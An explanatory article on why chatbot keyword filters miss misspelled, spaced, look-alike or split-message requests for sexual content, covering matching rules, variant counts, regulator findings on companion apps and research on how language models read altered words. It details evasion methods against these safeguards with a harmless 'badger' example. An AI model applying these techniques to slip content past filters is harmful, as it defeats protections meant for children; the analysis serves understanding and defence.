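# Why keyword filters miss misspelled and spaced-out requests for sexual content from chatbots

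## What is a keyword filter, and where does it sit in a chatbot?

A keyword filter is a program that blocks or masks any message containing an entry from a blocklist, which is a list of forbidden words and phrases. Forums and online games used these filters long before chatbots existed, mostly to hide swearing, and some chatbot services have since used them against sexual content. As in forums and games, a user can often get a message past the filter by misspelling a forbidden word or putting spaces between its letters. This matters in a chatbot because the language model that receives the message often understands it anyway.

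As a harmless example, an operator (the company that runs the chatbot) might forbid all talk of badgers and put the single entry "badger" on its blocklist. In the simplest design, the filter looks for an exact match, meaning the text must contain the entry character for character. It therefore blocks "Tell me about the badger" but misses "Tell me about the badgr". Some keyword filters first normalise the text, which means rewriting it into a standard form, for instance by deleting spaces and punctuation.

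### One message, three places to stop it

When a user types "Write me a bedtime story about a badger", the text goes to the operator's server, where a program can check it before the language model runs. A keyword filter placed there compares the request with a blocklist. If it finds a match, it returns a fixed notice, and the model never receives the request.

If the check finds nothing, or the operator runs no check, the server passes the text to the model, usually with the earlier conversation and a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). The model processes the text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and builds its reply one token at a time. Developers train models to decline certain requests, so the model may refuse the badger story even though no filter stopped it. That refusal comes from the model's training and anything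 the system prompt adds, and it depends on how the model interprets the whole request, not on a list of words.

The reply then goes through a final check before the user sees it. A keyword filter can search the reply just as it searched the user's message, and either withhold the whole reply or replace the offending word with asterisks.

A keyword filter can check the user's messages before they reach the model, the model's replies before they reach the user, or both, but it cannot replace the model's own refusals. Other tools can do the same checks. One is a classifier, a model trained to judge whether a text breaks a rule. People label a large number of messages as acceptable or unacceptable, and a developer trains the classifier on them. The classifier then scores each new message, and the operator blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Users may be unable to tell whether a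 keyword filter or a classifier blocked a message, because both can lead to the same notice.

The filter and the model read the same text separately. The filter compares characters against a blocklist and returns a yes or a no. If it finds no match, the server sends the user's original text to the model, which splits it into its own tokens. In a plain design, nothing else passes between them, so neither has access to how the other processed the text. "Badgr" can fail to match the blocklist and still lead the model to write about a badger, and nothing detects the conflict unless the operator adds a component for that.

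### Two kinds of error

The miss rate of a check is the share of rule-breaking texts that it lets through. If 100 messages ask for badgers and the filter stops 70 of them, its miss rate is 30%. A false positive is an acceptable text that the check wrongly blocks. For example, a filter that searches inside longer words will block "The lawyer kept badgering the witness" because "badgering" contains "badger", even though the sentence has nothing to do with animals.

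Neither figure means much alone, since a filter that blocks every message has a miss rate of zero and is useless. The same blocklist could also catch nearly every correctly spelled request and hardly any misspelled one, so a miss rate measured on correct spelling is almost no help in predicting how the filter will perform once users begin to alter theirs. Classifiers make both kinds of error too, but their operators can reduce one kind by moving the threshold and accepting more of the other. A blocklist's operator can only add entries, remove them or change the matching rule.

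### Why operators restrict sexual content

The chief reason is that children use these services. In 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, 8% had ever used an AI companion, meaning a chatbot sold as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of emotional support. That is roughly 200,000 children across Australia. Among those aged 13 to 17 who had used a companion or a general AI assistant, 4% said it had chatted with them about kissing or sex. That figure is small, but it combines both kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show the rate for companions alone.

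Age checks could keep children out without restricting what adults talk about, but eSafety found no robust age check at any of the four companion services it examined. The services relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age. Without a robust age check, a service has to check the text itself to keep sexual content from children. Under Australian codes whose final parts took effect on 9 March 2026, companion chatbots must either prevent sexually explicit material or put appropriate age assurance in place. eSafety warns that a company that breaches a direction to comply could face civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

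Operators also set their own policies, which differ more than the law does. During the months eSafety studied, Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, filtered sexual material for all users, but more strictly for minors. Chai and Chub AI let users turn such material on and off.

In February 2023, chatbots on the companion app Replika stopped responding to erotic advances in their usual way, after years of sexual conversations with users. Eugenia Kuyda, chief executive of the parent company Luka, confirmed that it had introduced new filtering and cited ethical and safety concerns, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. Early that month, the Italian data protection authority had barred Replika from processing Italians' data, partly because the app could not verify users' ages and minors could end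 up in sexual chats. Kuyda denied any link and said that work on the filter had begun long before the order, but The Decoder considered a link obvious.

Users complained on Reddit that the new filter also cut off relationship talk with nothing erotic in it. If they were right, those were false positives, though nobody counted them. Kuyda did not name a technique in her reported remarks. Luka could have used a word list, a classifier, a retrained model or some mixture, and any of these could have blocked too much. Other products described as "filtered" don't necessarily use a word list either.

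### What four companion services said they ran

There is better evidence for four other services: Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. On 16 October 2025, eSafety gave them legal notices asking, among other things, what they used to check users' prompts and their models' replies between 1 July and 30 September 2025. It published a summary of their answers in March 2026. The providers were legally required to answer truthfully, but eSafety ran no technical tests to check their answers. The table gives their answers on pornography, a category in which eSafety includes sexually explicit chats with children.

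| Service | Check on the user's prompt | Check on the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Classifiers alone in the under-18 version; classifiers and keyword blocklists on all other models | Classifiers |
| Chai | Tools on some models, none on 22% of them; the company described intent classification in place of keywords | A reward model on the models it hosted; no reply check on one model that a partner hosted |
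| Nomi | Classifiers and keyword blocklists on some models; no check on 50% of them | Tools on some models; none on the main proprietary model |
| Chub AI | None | None |

The percentages are shares of the models behind each service, including image and video models, so they do not show what share of text conversations went unchecked. The underlying counts are probably small. Nomi's figures are all multiples of one sixth, and those for Chai and Chub AI are multiples of one ninth, which would fit six models for Nomi and nine for each of the others.

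Character.AI reported the fullest set of checks. The company said it screened minors' prompts for sexual content with classifiers, which it had adjusted to block a greater share of harmful material, and added blocklists on the models for everyone else. The under-18 version did use a defined list of terms, but to direct users to help when they wrote about suicide or self-harm. eSafety records 3,164 user reports about pornography at Character.AI that the company confirmed as breaches of its terms in those three months, compared with 504 at Chai. Some material therefore got past the checks, but the counts are not enough to rank the two services, because Character.AI is much larger and the total number of conversations is not given.

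Chai is the clearest example of why a filter need not look for keywords. It said that it classified the intent of a conversation, meaning the user's goal, and did not flag individual words. When its classifiers flagged a prompt as an attempt to generate child sexual abuse material or as an intent to self-harm, a different model took over and answered that the message was inappropriate. For replies, Chai used a reward model, which generally scores possible replies so that the system can favour those with better scores. For one proprietary model, it left safety to an outside partner that checked prompts but not replies. eSafety does not name the partner or describe its method.

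Nomi's setup is less clear. It reported both classifiers and blocklists, but where eSafety specifies which models had blocklists, it mentions image and video models, so it is unclear whether any word list screened ordinary text chat. Half of Nomi's models, including its proprietary one, had no check on prompts for pornography. The proprietary model is presumably the language model users talk to, since Nomi said it trained no models on images. The findings on replies are inconsistent. The share of Nomi's models without a check for pornography is 33% in the main text but 67% in the description of the accompanying chart, though the main text specifies that the unchecked models included the main proprietary one. Nomi also blocked certain keywords in the descriptions from which users create companions. This blocklist screened characters before any conversation started, to prevent ones that presented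 as minors.

Of the four services, only Chub AI relied on a word list alone to check the text of prompts. The list blocked words and phrases to prevent new child sexual abuse material, meaning material not yet in the databases of confirmed material, and Chub AI applied it to 56% of its models. It did not check prompts for pornography, so users had no prompt filter to evade by misspelling a request for it. On some models, it also ran two tools that searched the images users uploaded for known abuse material. It ran no tools on replies and instead relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

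These answers describe the third quarter of 2025, and the services have changed since. According to eSafety, by March 2026 Character.AI had introduced age assurance for Australian users and removed chat from its under-18 version, Chub AI had withdrawn from Australia, Chai had ended free access to its companions there, and Nomi had committed to further age assurance. Nomi also said it had added a hidden instruction to every companion to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. This instruction works through the model rather than a filter.

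Character.AI's future now depends on a court. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 but kept the platform running, according to its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general opposed a sale that would include users' chat histories. They alleged that AI characters had drawn children and adults into explicit sexual conversations in some of those chats, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The allegation comes from parties to the dispute and includes no count. On 2 December the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which is to keep operating the platform but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement, lists a court hearing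 on 7 and 8 December and an expected closing around the end of the month. It does not mention which checks on text the buyer will keep.

Little public information is available for judging the word lists themselves. eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool. Chub AI had none, and Nomi no longer recorded the rates for some tools and did not know them for others. Chai answered with "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI said that its monitoring could not be expressed as an error rate. The published findings do not include any blocklist entries or details of how Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI compared messages with their lists, such as whether they required an exact match or normalised the text first. eSafety withheld some details that could affect public safety, so the companies may have disclosed more to the regulator than it published.

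## Why does one changed letter or added space defeat an exact match?

A computer stores text as a string, or sequence of characters, and stores each character as a number. In the usual encoding, "a" is 97, "b" is 98 and a space is 32. To look for an exact match, a filter compares the numbers in a blocklist entry with the numbers in the message, pair by pair, and finds a match only if every pair is equal. It does not measure how close two strings are.

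Suppose the entry is "badger" and the message is "The badgr sleeps". The filter lines up the entry with the start of the message and compares "b" with "T". They differ, so it moves the entry along by one character and tries again. It fails immediately at "h", at "e" and at the space. At the fifth character of the message, the two strings begin to agree:

| Entry | b | a | d | g | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
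| Message | b | a | d | g | r | space |
| Result | equal | equal | equal | equal | different | not compared |

The filter abandons this attempt at the one difference, even though the first four pairs are equal. It then tries the remaining starting points, none of which begins with "b". A six-letter entry has 11 possible starting points in this 16-character message, and the filter rules them all out in 15 comparisons. It reports no match, just as it would for a message about the weather. Faster search methods skip starting points that cannot succeed, but they give the same answer.

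An added space defeats the match in the same way. In "The bad ger sleeps", the first three letters of "badger" match, but then the filter compares "g" with the space. The space is a character with its own number, even though a reader takes it for a gap inside a word.

A strict comparison would also miss "Badger", because the code for a capital "B" is 66, while the code for a small "b" is 98. Most products handle this one difference. Discord's *Auto Moderation*, developer documentation for a chat platform used by online communities, specifies that keyword matching is case-insensitive. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering*, which covers a gateway between applications and language models, gives the same default.

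### Whole words, substrings and patterns

Companies still sell exact matching to people who build chatbots. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter on Amazon's cloud service that blocks exact matches of listed words and phrases in both prompts and replies. Microsoft lets customers set each blocklist entry as either an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that can cover several spellings. Products also differ in whether an entry can match part of a longer word.

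Under whole-word matching, an entry matches only when it appears as a separate word. TrueFoundry's filter works this way by default, as does the one described in *Denied words*, a chatbot product's help page, where the entry "crypto" matches "crypto!" but not "cryptography". An entry for "badger" would catch "badger!" but miss "badgers", so even an ordinary plural needs its own entry. Discord's documentation requires white space around a whole word. That rule, read literally, would also miss "badger!", though the live product may still catch it.

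Substring matching finds the entry anywhere, including inside a longer word. It catches "badgers" without a separate entry, but it also flags the lawyer's "badgering" by mistake. *The Gray Area* (2026) describes a real case from Reddit, where an automatic rule against the string "tren" removed a comment containing "entrenched". The rule was meant to stop discussion of transgender topics, but the comment was about education.

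Discord lets moderators set how each entry matches by adding asterisks. By its rules, `badger*` would match words that start with "badger", `*badger` words that end with it, and `*badger*` any text that contains it. None of the three matches "badgr", because an asterisk only allows extra characters before or after the entry, and the entry must be intact.

A regular expression can allow for changes inside the word. In the pattern `b[a@]dge?r`, the square brackets accept either "a" or "@", and the question mark makes the "e" optional, so the pattern matches "badger", "b@dger", "badgr" and "b@dgr". The table compares it with the two simpler rules.

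| Text | Whole word "badger" | Substring "badger" | Pattern `b[a@]dge?r` |
|---|---|---|---|
| badger | match | match | match |
| badgers | no match | match | match |
| badgering | no match | match | match |
| badgr | no match | no match | match |
| b@dger | no match | no match | match |
| bagder | no match | no match | no match |
| bad ger | no match | no match | no match |

The last two rows fail because the pattern's author did not allow for swapped letters or spaces. A looser pattern would catch more variants, but it could also match unrelated words. A full stop in a regular expression stands for any character, so `b.dger` covers every replacement of the "a", but it also matches the start of "budgerigar". Discord warns moderators that a badly written pattern could stop all users from sending acceptable messages, and it allows only ten patterns, according to its help page. Stream, which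 supplies chat software to app developers, allows 100 per filter and recommends marking word boundaries so that a pattern does not match inside longer words.

### What each alteration does to the string

The table sorts altered spellings by how the string changes and shows where the comparison with the entry stops once the filter has lined up the two "b"s.

| Change | Example | Where the comparison stops |
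|---|---|---|
| Substitution: one letter replaces another | badgar | fifth character: "e" against "a" |
| Deletion: a letter disappears | badgr | fifth character: "e" against whatever follows the "g" |
| Insertion: an extra letter appears | baddger | fourth character: "g" against "d" |
| Swap: two neighbouring letters change places | bagder | third character: "d" against "g" |
| Separator: a space or punctuation mark appears between letters | bad ger | fourth character: "g" against the space |
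| Look-alike: a similar-looking symbol replaces a letter | b4dger | second character: "a" against "4" |
| Division: the word continues in another message | "bad", then "ger" | neither message is long enough to hold the entry |

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, measure the distance between a misspelling and the intended word using the standard operations of substitution, deletion, insertion and swap. They note that most spelling errors change a single letter, so many users who get past a filter this way may simply have mistyped. Accidental misspellings can cause an exact search to miss many results. In *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources* (2018), adding misspellings to a search for social media posts that mentioned certain cancer terms increased the yield by more than 67%. That figure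 is not an estimate for chatbots, because medical terms are harder to spell than most words on a blocklist.

Separators form a separate class because they also change where words begin and end. A whole-word filter treats "bad ger" as two words, neither of which is on the list. Look-alikes can be harder to notice than the "4" in the table. The Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that looks the same as the Latin "a" in most typefaces, but its number is 1072 instead of 97. A moderator may therefore see a correctly spelled "badger" that the filter missed.

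Division, unlike the other methods, leaves every letter unchanged and in order. It works when the filter checks each message separately, a weakness that Kaushik and colleagues (2026) also observed on a children's gaming platform in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. A chatbot's model usually receives the earlier conversation too, so it gets both halves, while the filter compares only one at a time. Even if the filter checked the whole conversation as a single text, an exact match would normally fail because a line break or another marker would separate the halves.

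These classes describe strings and do not always correspond to what a writer has in mind. Someone who spells "badger" as it sounds might write "bajer", which is one idea but two edits, a deletion and a substitution. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) sorts alterations by sound, shape, script, order of characters and added symbols, which is closer to the writer's view. That scheme helps explain how a reader recovers the word, but whether an exact match fails depends only on the string.

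### Counting the variants

How many entries would an operator need to cover one word? It depends on which changes count. For "badger", which has six different letters, the single edits are easy to work out with an alphabet of 26 letters:

- **Substitutions:** each of the 6 letters can give way to 25 others, so there are 6 × 25 = 150.
- **Deletions:** any one of the 6 letters can go, which gives 6.
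- **Insertions:** a new letter can go in 7 places (before the word, after it or in any of the 5 gaps), and there are 26 letters to choose from. That makes 7 × 26 = 182. However, a second "d" gives "baddger" whether it goes before or after the original "d", and the same is true of each of the other letters. Removing these 6 duplicates leaves 176.
- **Swaps:** there are 5 pairs of neighbouring letters, so 5 swaps.

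The total is 150 + 6 + 176 + 5 = 337. Peter Norvig's essay *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* gives the formula 54*n* + 25 for a word of *n* letters, or 349 for six letters. That is 12 more because the formula includes the 6 duplicate insertions and 6 "substitutions" of a letter for itself.

A whole-word match on "badger" misses all 337 strings. A substring match catches the 52 that add a letter at the beginning or end (26 each), because they still contain "badger", but it misses the other 285.

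Separators raise the number further. Suppose a user can leave each of the five gaps between the letters of "badger" empty or fill it with a space, a full stop or a hyphen. The choices are independent, so four options per gap give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. One of these is "badger" itself, which leaves 1,023 altered forms.

Now suppose that each letter also has three look-alikes, so it has four options, as each gap does. The six letters and five gaps give 11 independent choices, or 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 possible strings, including the original. This count excludes misspellings, doubled separators and divided messages.

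Not all of these strings are useful to the user. Deleting the last letter of "badger" gives "badge" and replacing it with "s" gives "badges", and nobody would read either as an animal. Ordinary typing errors often produce real words too, and Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which 25% to 40% of spelling errors did so. A string with six look-alike characters and a separator in every gap may be illegible. The count of 4.2 million is therefore an upper limit on the usable strings of this kind, and the true number depends on what the model can read. If only 1% were readable, there would still be about 42,000.

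Commercial blocklists are much smaller than that. AWS allows 10,000 custom items. Microsoft has the same limit, which applies to each list in one of its services and to all lists combined in another, Content Safety. A list of 10,000 could hold all the separator variants of nine six-letter words, or all the single-letter edits of 29. Discord allows 1,000 terms in each custom rule, which is too few for the separator variants of "badger" alone. AWS also limits each item to three words. If it counts words by spaces, an operator could not enter "b a d g e r", because that would count as six.

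However, a pattern can be far shorter than the list it replaces, so the size of the list is not a decisive objection. The regular expression `b[ .-]?a[ .-]?d[ .-]?g[ .-]?e[ .-]?r` makes a space, full stop or hyphen optional in each gap. It has 36 characters and covers all 1,024 combinations. Adding three look-alikes for each letter would cover all 4.2 million strings but lengthen the pattern to 66 characters, slightly over Stream's limit of 60.

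The pattern catches only the changes that its author thought of. It misses "bad,ger" because it doesn't allow a comma, and it misses the word with two spaces in one gap because it allows only one. It also blocks a harmless warning about "bad germs", which contains the letters of "badger" in order with a single space among them.

### Strings and meanings

An operator who forbids talk of badgers wants to block a topic, but the blocklist entry "badger" is only a string that usually goes with that topic. The filter misses "badgr" because the "e" is gone, and it flags "badgering the witness" even though the phrase isn't about the animal. It is working correctly in both cases, since it only checks whether those six characters appear together in that order.

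Extra entries and better patterns let the filter recognise more strings. This may bring it closer to the rule, but it still can't test for meaning. A user can ask about "the striped animal that lives in a sett" with every word spelled correctly, so altered spellings are only part of what a blocklist misses. Such rewordings may even be more common than altered spellings. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined toxic passages in posts from gaming communities on the Chinese platform Weibo and found that slang and memes made up about 26% of them, while words altered by sound or appearance made up about 5%. Those posts were written for other people, so the proportions may well differ in requests to chatbots.

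### Why the effort is unequal

The operator has to anticipate the variants users will try for every word on the list without blocking too many acceptable messages, but a user needs only one variant that passes. The user also sees immediately whether a variant worked, because the system returns either a block notice or a reply.

Repeated attempts can defeat a filter that blocks most variants of a word. Suppose an operator has covered 90% of the readable variants, and a user picks variants at random. Each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the operator raises coverage to 99%, the user needs 69 attempts for an even chance, which is still possible for a patient person. Real users don't choose at random, and someone who notices that the filter catches spaces but not misspellings will do better than these figures suggest.

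Operators can discourage attempts to evade a filter. Discord, for instance, lets moderators temporarily suspend a member whose message triggers a custom rule. It also keeps its ready-made word lists secret so that people can't easily work out how to get around them. This makes the first guess harder, but users can still see whether a particular message went through.

Maintaining a filter list is also hard work. *Tools Against Harassment*, by the American anti-hate organisation ADL, draws on interviews with 19 people who publish content online. One shared a YouTube filter list of more than 100 phrases, some of which were alternative spellings of the same terms. Three others used no word filter because they feared losing too many innocent comments. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, interviewed 23 disabled social media users, and those who had set up word filters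 found them laborious and not always reliable. These people were protecting themselves from abuse, often with little more than a text box. A chatbot company has engineers and can apply one list to all its users, which means much less work per user, but it still has to guess spellings in advance.

Even a long list needs updating. According to *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022), lists of forbidden words are difficult to prepare because people constantly invent new forms. Email providers faced this problem much earlier. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) reports that the first spam filters looked for obvious words, and spammers responded by breaking up or misspelling those words. When retrained filters caught one technique, the spammers switched to another.

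## How can the model still read the altered word?

A language model converts a message into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, rather than checking words against a list of spellings. The pieces of a misspelled word often end up with nearly the same numbers as the correct spelling would have had. Here, "reading" an altered word means only that the model responds much as it would have to the correct one.

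### From letters to tokens

A tokenizer is a program that divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many models build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text and joins it into a new unit. It repeats this, counting the new units as well, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A frequent word such as "the" soon becomes a single unit, while a rare word stays in several pieces. The pieces don't always follow the word's structure. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might divide into "un", "h" and "appiness".

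A misspelling turns a frequent word into a rare string. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) shows a tokenizer that keeps "young" whole but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with age. The extra "e" separates the "n" from the "g", so the tokenizer can't assemble "young" and uses other units from its vocabulary instead.

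A user who misspells one word in a request sends the model a few odd tokens among many ordinary ones. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed 10% of the words in school maths problems by replacing one character in each with its neighbour on the keyboard. The average problem grew from 59 tokens to 62.

The model looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. The token "you" has one vector, not one for each letter, so it is not obvious how the model could connect "you" and "neg" with "young". It may do so partly because these vectors carry some information about spelling, especially in larger models, according to earlier research reviewed in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). Misspellings in the training text may also help. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) suggests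 this as one possible reason why some models handle scrambled words so well, but does not test it.

### How the layers put a word back together

Each layer of the network has two main parts. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to a later token's existing vector. A feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately and can add information that the model learned in training. Through these additions, the vector for "neg" can gradually come to represent "young".

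Kaplan and colleagues followed this process in Meta's Llama 2 7B model. They took words that the model normally handles as one token and fed them in pieces, for instance "cats" as "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they found the entry in the model's vocabulary closest to the vector of the last piece. Matches with the original word became common from layer 8, and the match rate peaked at more than 80% in layer 15. In total, 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer.

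Typing errors made the task harder. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one, the rate peaked at about 40%, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer. The model may still have read some of the remaining words, since a vector can carry much of a word's meaning without being closest to that word's vocabulary entry.

The model seems to rebuild the word in two steps. Across 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended heavily to the first token in the model's initial two or three layers, and that attention then fell by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks then supplied the whole word. To test whether this second step mattered, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward results for the whole word, which affected only about 5% of layers. The share of words the model rebuilt dropped from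 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of results at random made almost no difference.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the rebuilt word affected the model's answers. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the results that carried the country's name, and to 74% when they removed others at random. Both removal tests used correctly spelled words in unusual pieces, so they are better evidence about joining tokens than about correcting letters. But the two processes seem to be connected, because in the experiment with typing errors, the feed-forward results matched the correct word at some layer in 70% of cases.

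Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. This lexicon is incomplete. When they gave the model a single vector from the end of a longer word and asked it to repeat the word, it failed for 22.6% of the words, whichever layer the vector came from. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares a tokenizer's usual divisions with random ones and with one token per character, and reports that models tolerate unusual divisions better in some languages than in others.

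### Neurons that respond to typing errors

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that process misspellings. They tested ten models from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to name a word from its dictionary definition, so that "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". For each model, the researchers kept only the definitions it answered correctly when they were spelled correctly. They then measured how strongly each token influenced the model's prediction and inserted a random letter or digit into the most influential word.

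To separate the effect of the wrong letter from the effect of the extra tokens, they also prepared a version in which the word was spelled correctly but split into as many tokens as the misspelled one, such as "y" and "oung". They measured the activity of each neuron, meaning one of the intermediate values that a feed-forward network computes. A neuron's score was its average activity on the misspelled text minus the higher of its average activities on the correct text and the split text. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons".

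The researchers then disabled these neurons by setting their output to zero, and did the same to an equal number of random neurons for comparison. The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the ten models. Every model scores 100% with correct spelling and nothing disabled, because the researchers had chosen the definitions to ensure this.

| Model | One typo, nothing disabled | One typo, random neurons disabled | One typo, typo neurons disabled | No typo, typo neurons disabled |
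|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 87% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 94% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 61% | 46% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 93% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92% | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 96% | 85% | 93% |

Disabling the typo neurons lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones in all ten models. But it also lowered accuracy on correctly spelled definitions, and in six models that drop was larger, in percentage points, than the drop on misspelled text. Accuracy fell further on misspelled text only in three of the four Qwen models. The name "typo neurons" therefore overstates how specialized these neurons are. They probably help with word forms and grammar in general, as Tsuji and colleagues themselves suggest, and a misspelling activates them more strongly.

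The Gemma 2 models had many of these neurons in their early layers, while the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in their late ones. All three families had many in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with the wider context. The researchers infer that early and late layers repair a word from its neighbours and that middle layers use the rest of the sentence. They did not test this by removing the context.

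They also looked at attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The heads that responded most to errors tended to spread their attention over more of the text instead of concentrating on a few tokens. Disabling these heads gave less clear results. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy on misspelled text fell from 92% to 41%, compared with 88% when random heads were disabled. But in Gemma 2 27B, disabling random heads lowered accuracy more, to 33% compared with 67%, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped below 10% in both cases. The method can't distinguish a component that repairs an error from one that the error disrupts, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

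### Choosing between possible words

Suppose that a user writes "the bagder dug a tunnel". The string "bagder" could be "badger" with two letters swapped or "bagger", a person who packs shopping into bags, with a "d" in place of the second "g". Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the two:

P(word | string) ∝ P(word in this context) × P(string | word)

The probability that the writer meant a certain word, given the string on the page, is proportional to how likely the word is in that place multiplied by how likely a person who means that word is to write this string. Spelling correctors have long used this approach, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the noisy channel.

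Suppose "badger" has a probability of 0.02 in this sentence and "bagger" has a probability of 0.0001, and both alterations are equally likely, at 0.001. If these are the only candidates, the calculation is as follows.

| Word | In this context | Alteration to "bagder" | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| badger | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 99.5% |
| bagger | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.5% |

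The alteration probability is the same in both rows, so it cancels out and only the context determines which word is more likely. Replacing "g" with "d" would have to be 200 times as likely as the swap for "bagger" to be as likely as "badger". In "the bagder packed my groceries", the context would favour "bagger" instead.

The formula describes the inference a careful reader would make from these probabilities. The network may not store or multiply such numbers. The experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen show vectors changing from layer to layer, but none found a component that computes Bayes' rule.

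There is good evidence that context could settle most cases where a scrambled word has more than one possible reading. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, searched the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, for words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". Only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words had such a partner. When they ignored the order of all the letters, which also matches "badger" with "barged", the number rose to 13,904, or 1.27%. They then blanked out these words in sentences and had BERT, a language model from 2018, choose between the candidates. It picked the right word about 97% of the time under both rules. BERT saw no scrambled text, so this result measures how much the context reveals, not how well a model reads scrambled words.

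It is less clear whether models make much use of that context. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three Llama models words with scrambled inner letters and compared each model's vector for the scrambled word with its vector for the original. Blanking out some or all of the surrounding words hardly changed how similar the two vectors were, even when all the inner letters were scrambled. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found only slightly lower rates when they left out the context.

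These results may fit the Bayesian account better than they first seem to. Wang and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters, such as "relationship", which they turned into "relatinioshp". No other English word is close to that string, so context isn't needed to identify it. Short words have more neighbours, and the spelling of "bagder" alone doesn't settle which word was meant. An experiment on short words with close competitors would better test whether context matters.

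### How well models read lightly altered text

In an early demonstration in 2023, Cao and colleagues scrambled the letters in news sentences, published too recently for the models to have memorised them, and asked several models to restore the originals. Even when every letter in every word was out of place, OpenAI's GPT-4 removed more than 95% of the differences between the scrambled sentence and the original. Other models performed reasonably close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but fell behind when those moved too.

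The researchers also asked questions about the scrambled sentences, since a model might read a text well enough to use it without being able to restore it. They compared GPT-4's accuracy on scrambled sentences with its accuracy when the sentences were intact and when random letters replaced the words. With the words fully scrambled, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the accuracy it gained from having intact sentences instead of random letters. On maths questions, where each model first saw worked examples in normal spelling, scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%. A user would need far less scrambling than this to get past an exact-match filter.

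Tsuji and colleagues' definitions are closer to a short chatbot request, because the error is in the most important word and there is little other text to help the model interpret it. With one character inserted, the largest Gemma and Qwen models still had 95% and 96% of their answers correct, while the smallest Llama had only 69%. Not all companion services run large models, so a misspelling may be a real obstacle to the user on some of them.

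Zhu and colleagues tested newer models on four sets of questions on reading, everyday physical knowledge, continuing a passage and school maths. They altered one character per word in 10% of the words, by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two letters.

| Model | Correct spelling | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
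| GPT-5.4, thinking mode | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

These losses are surprisingly large for such light damage. Thinking mode, in which GPT-5.4 reasons at length before it answers, made them worse. Longer prompts don't explain the losses, because adding fillers such as "um" to the smaller models' questions had little effect.

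Still, the figures measure correct answers, not recognised words. Most of the maths failures came from damaged numbers, which a reader can seldom work out from the rest of the problem, though misspelled words often can be. A small misunderstanding also matters less in a request for a story about a badger, which has no single right answer. The size of the effect also varies within the paper. With the same rate of keyboard errors, Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 percentage points on maths problems in the main test but only 5 in a smaller one.

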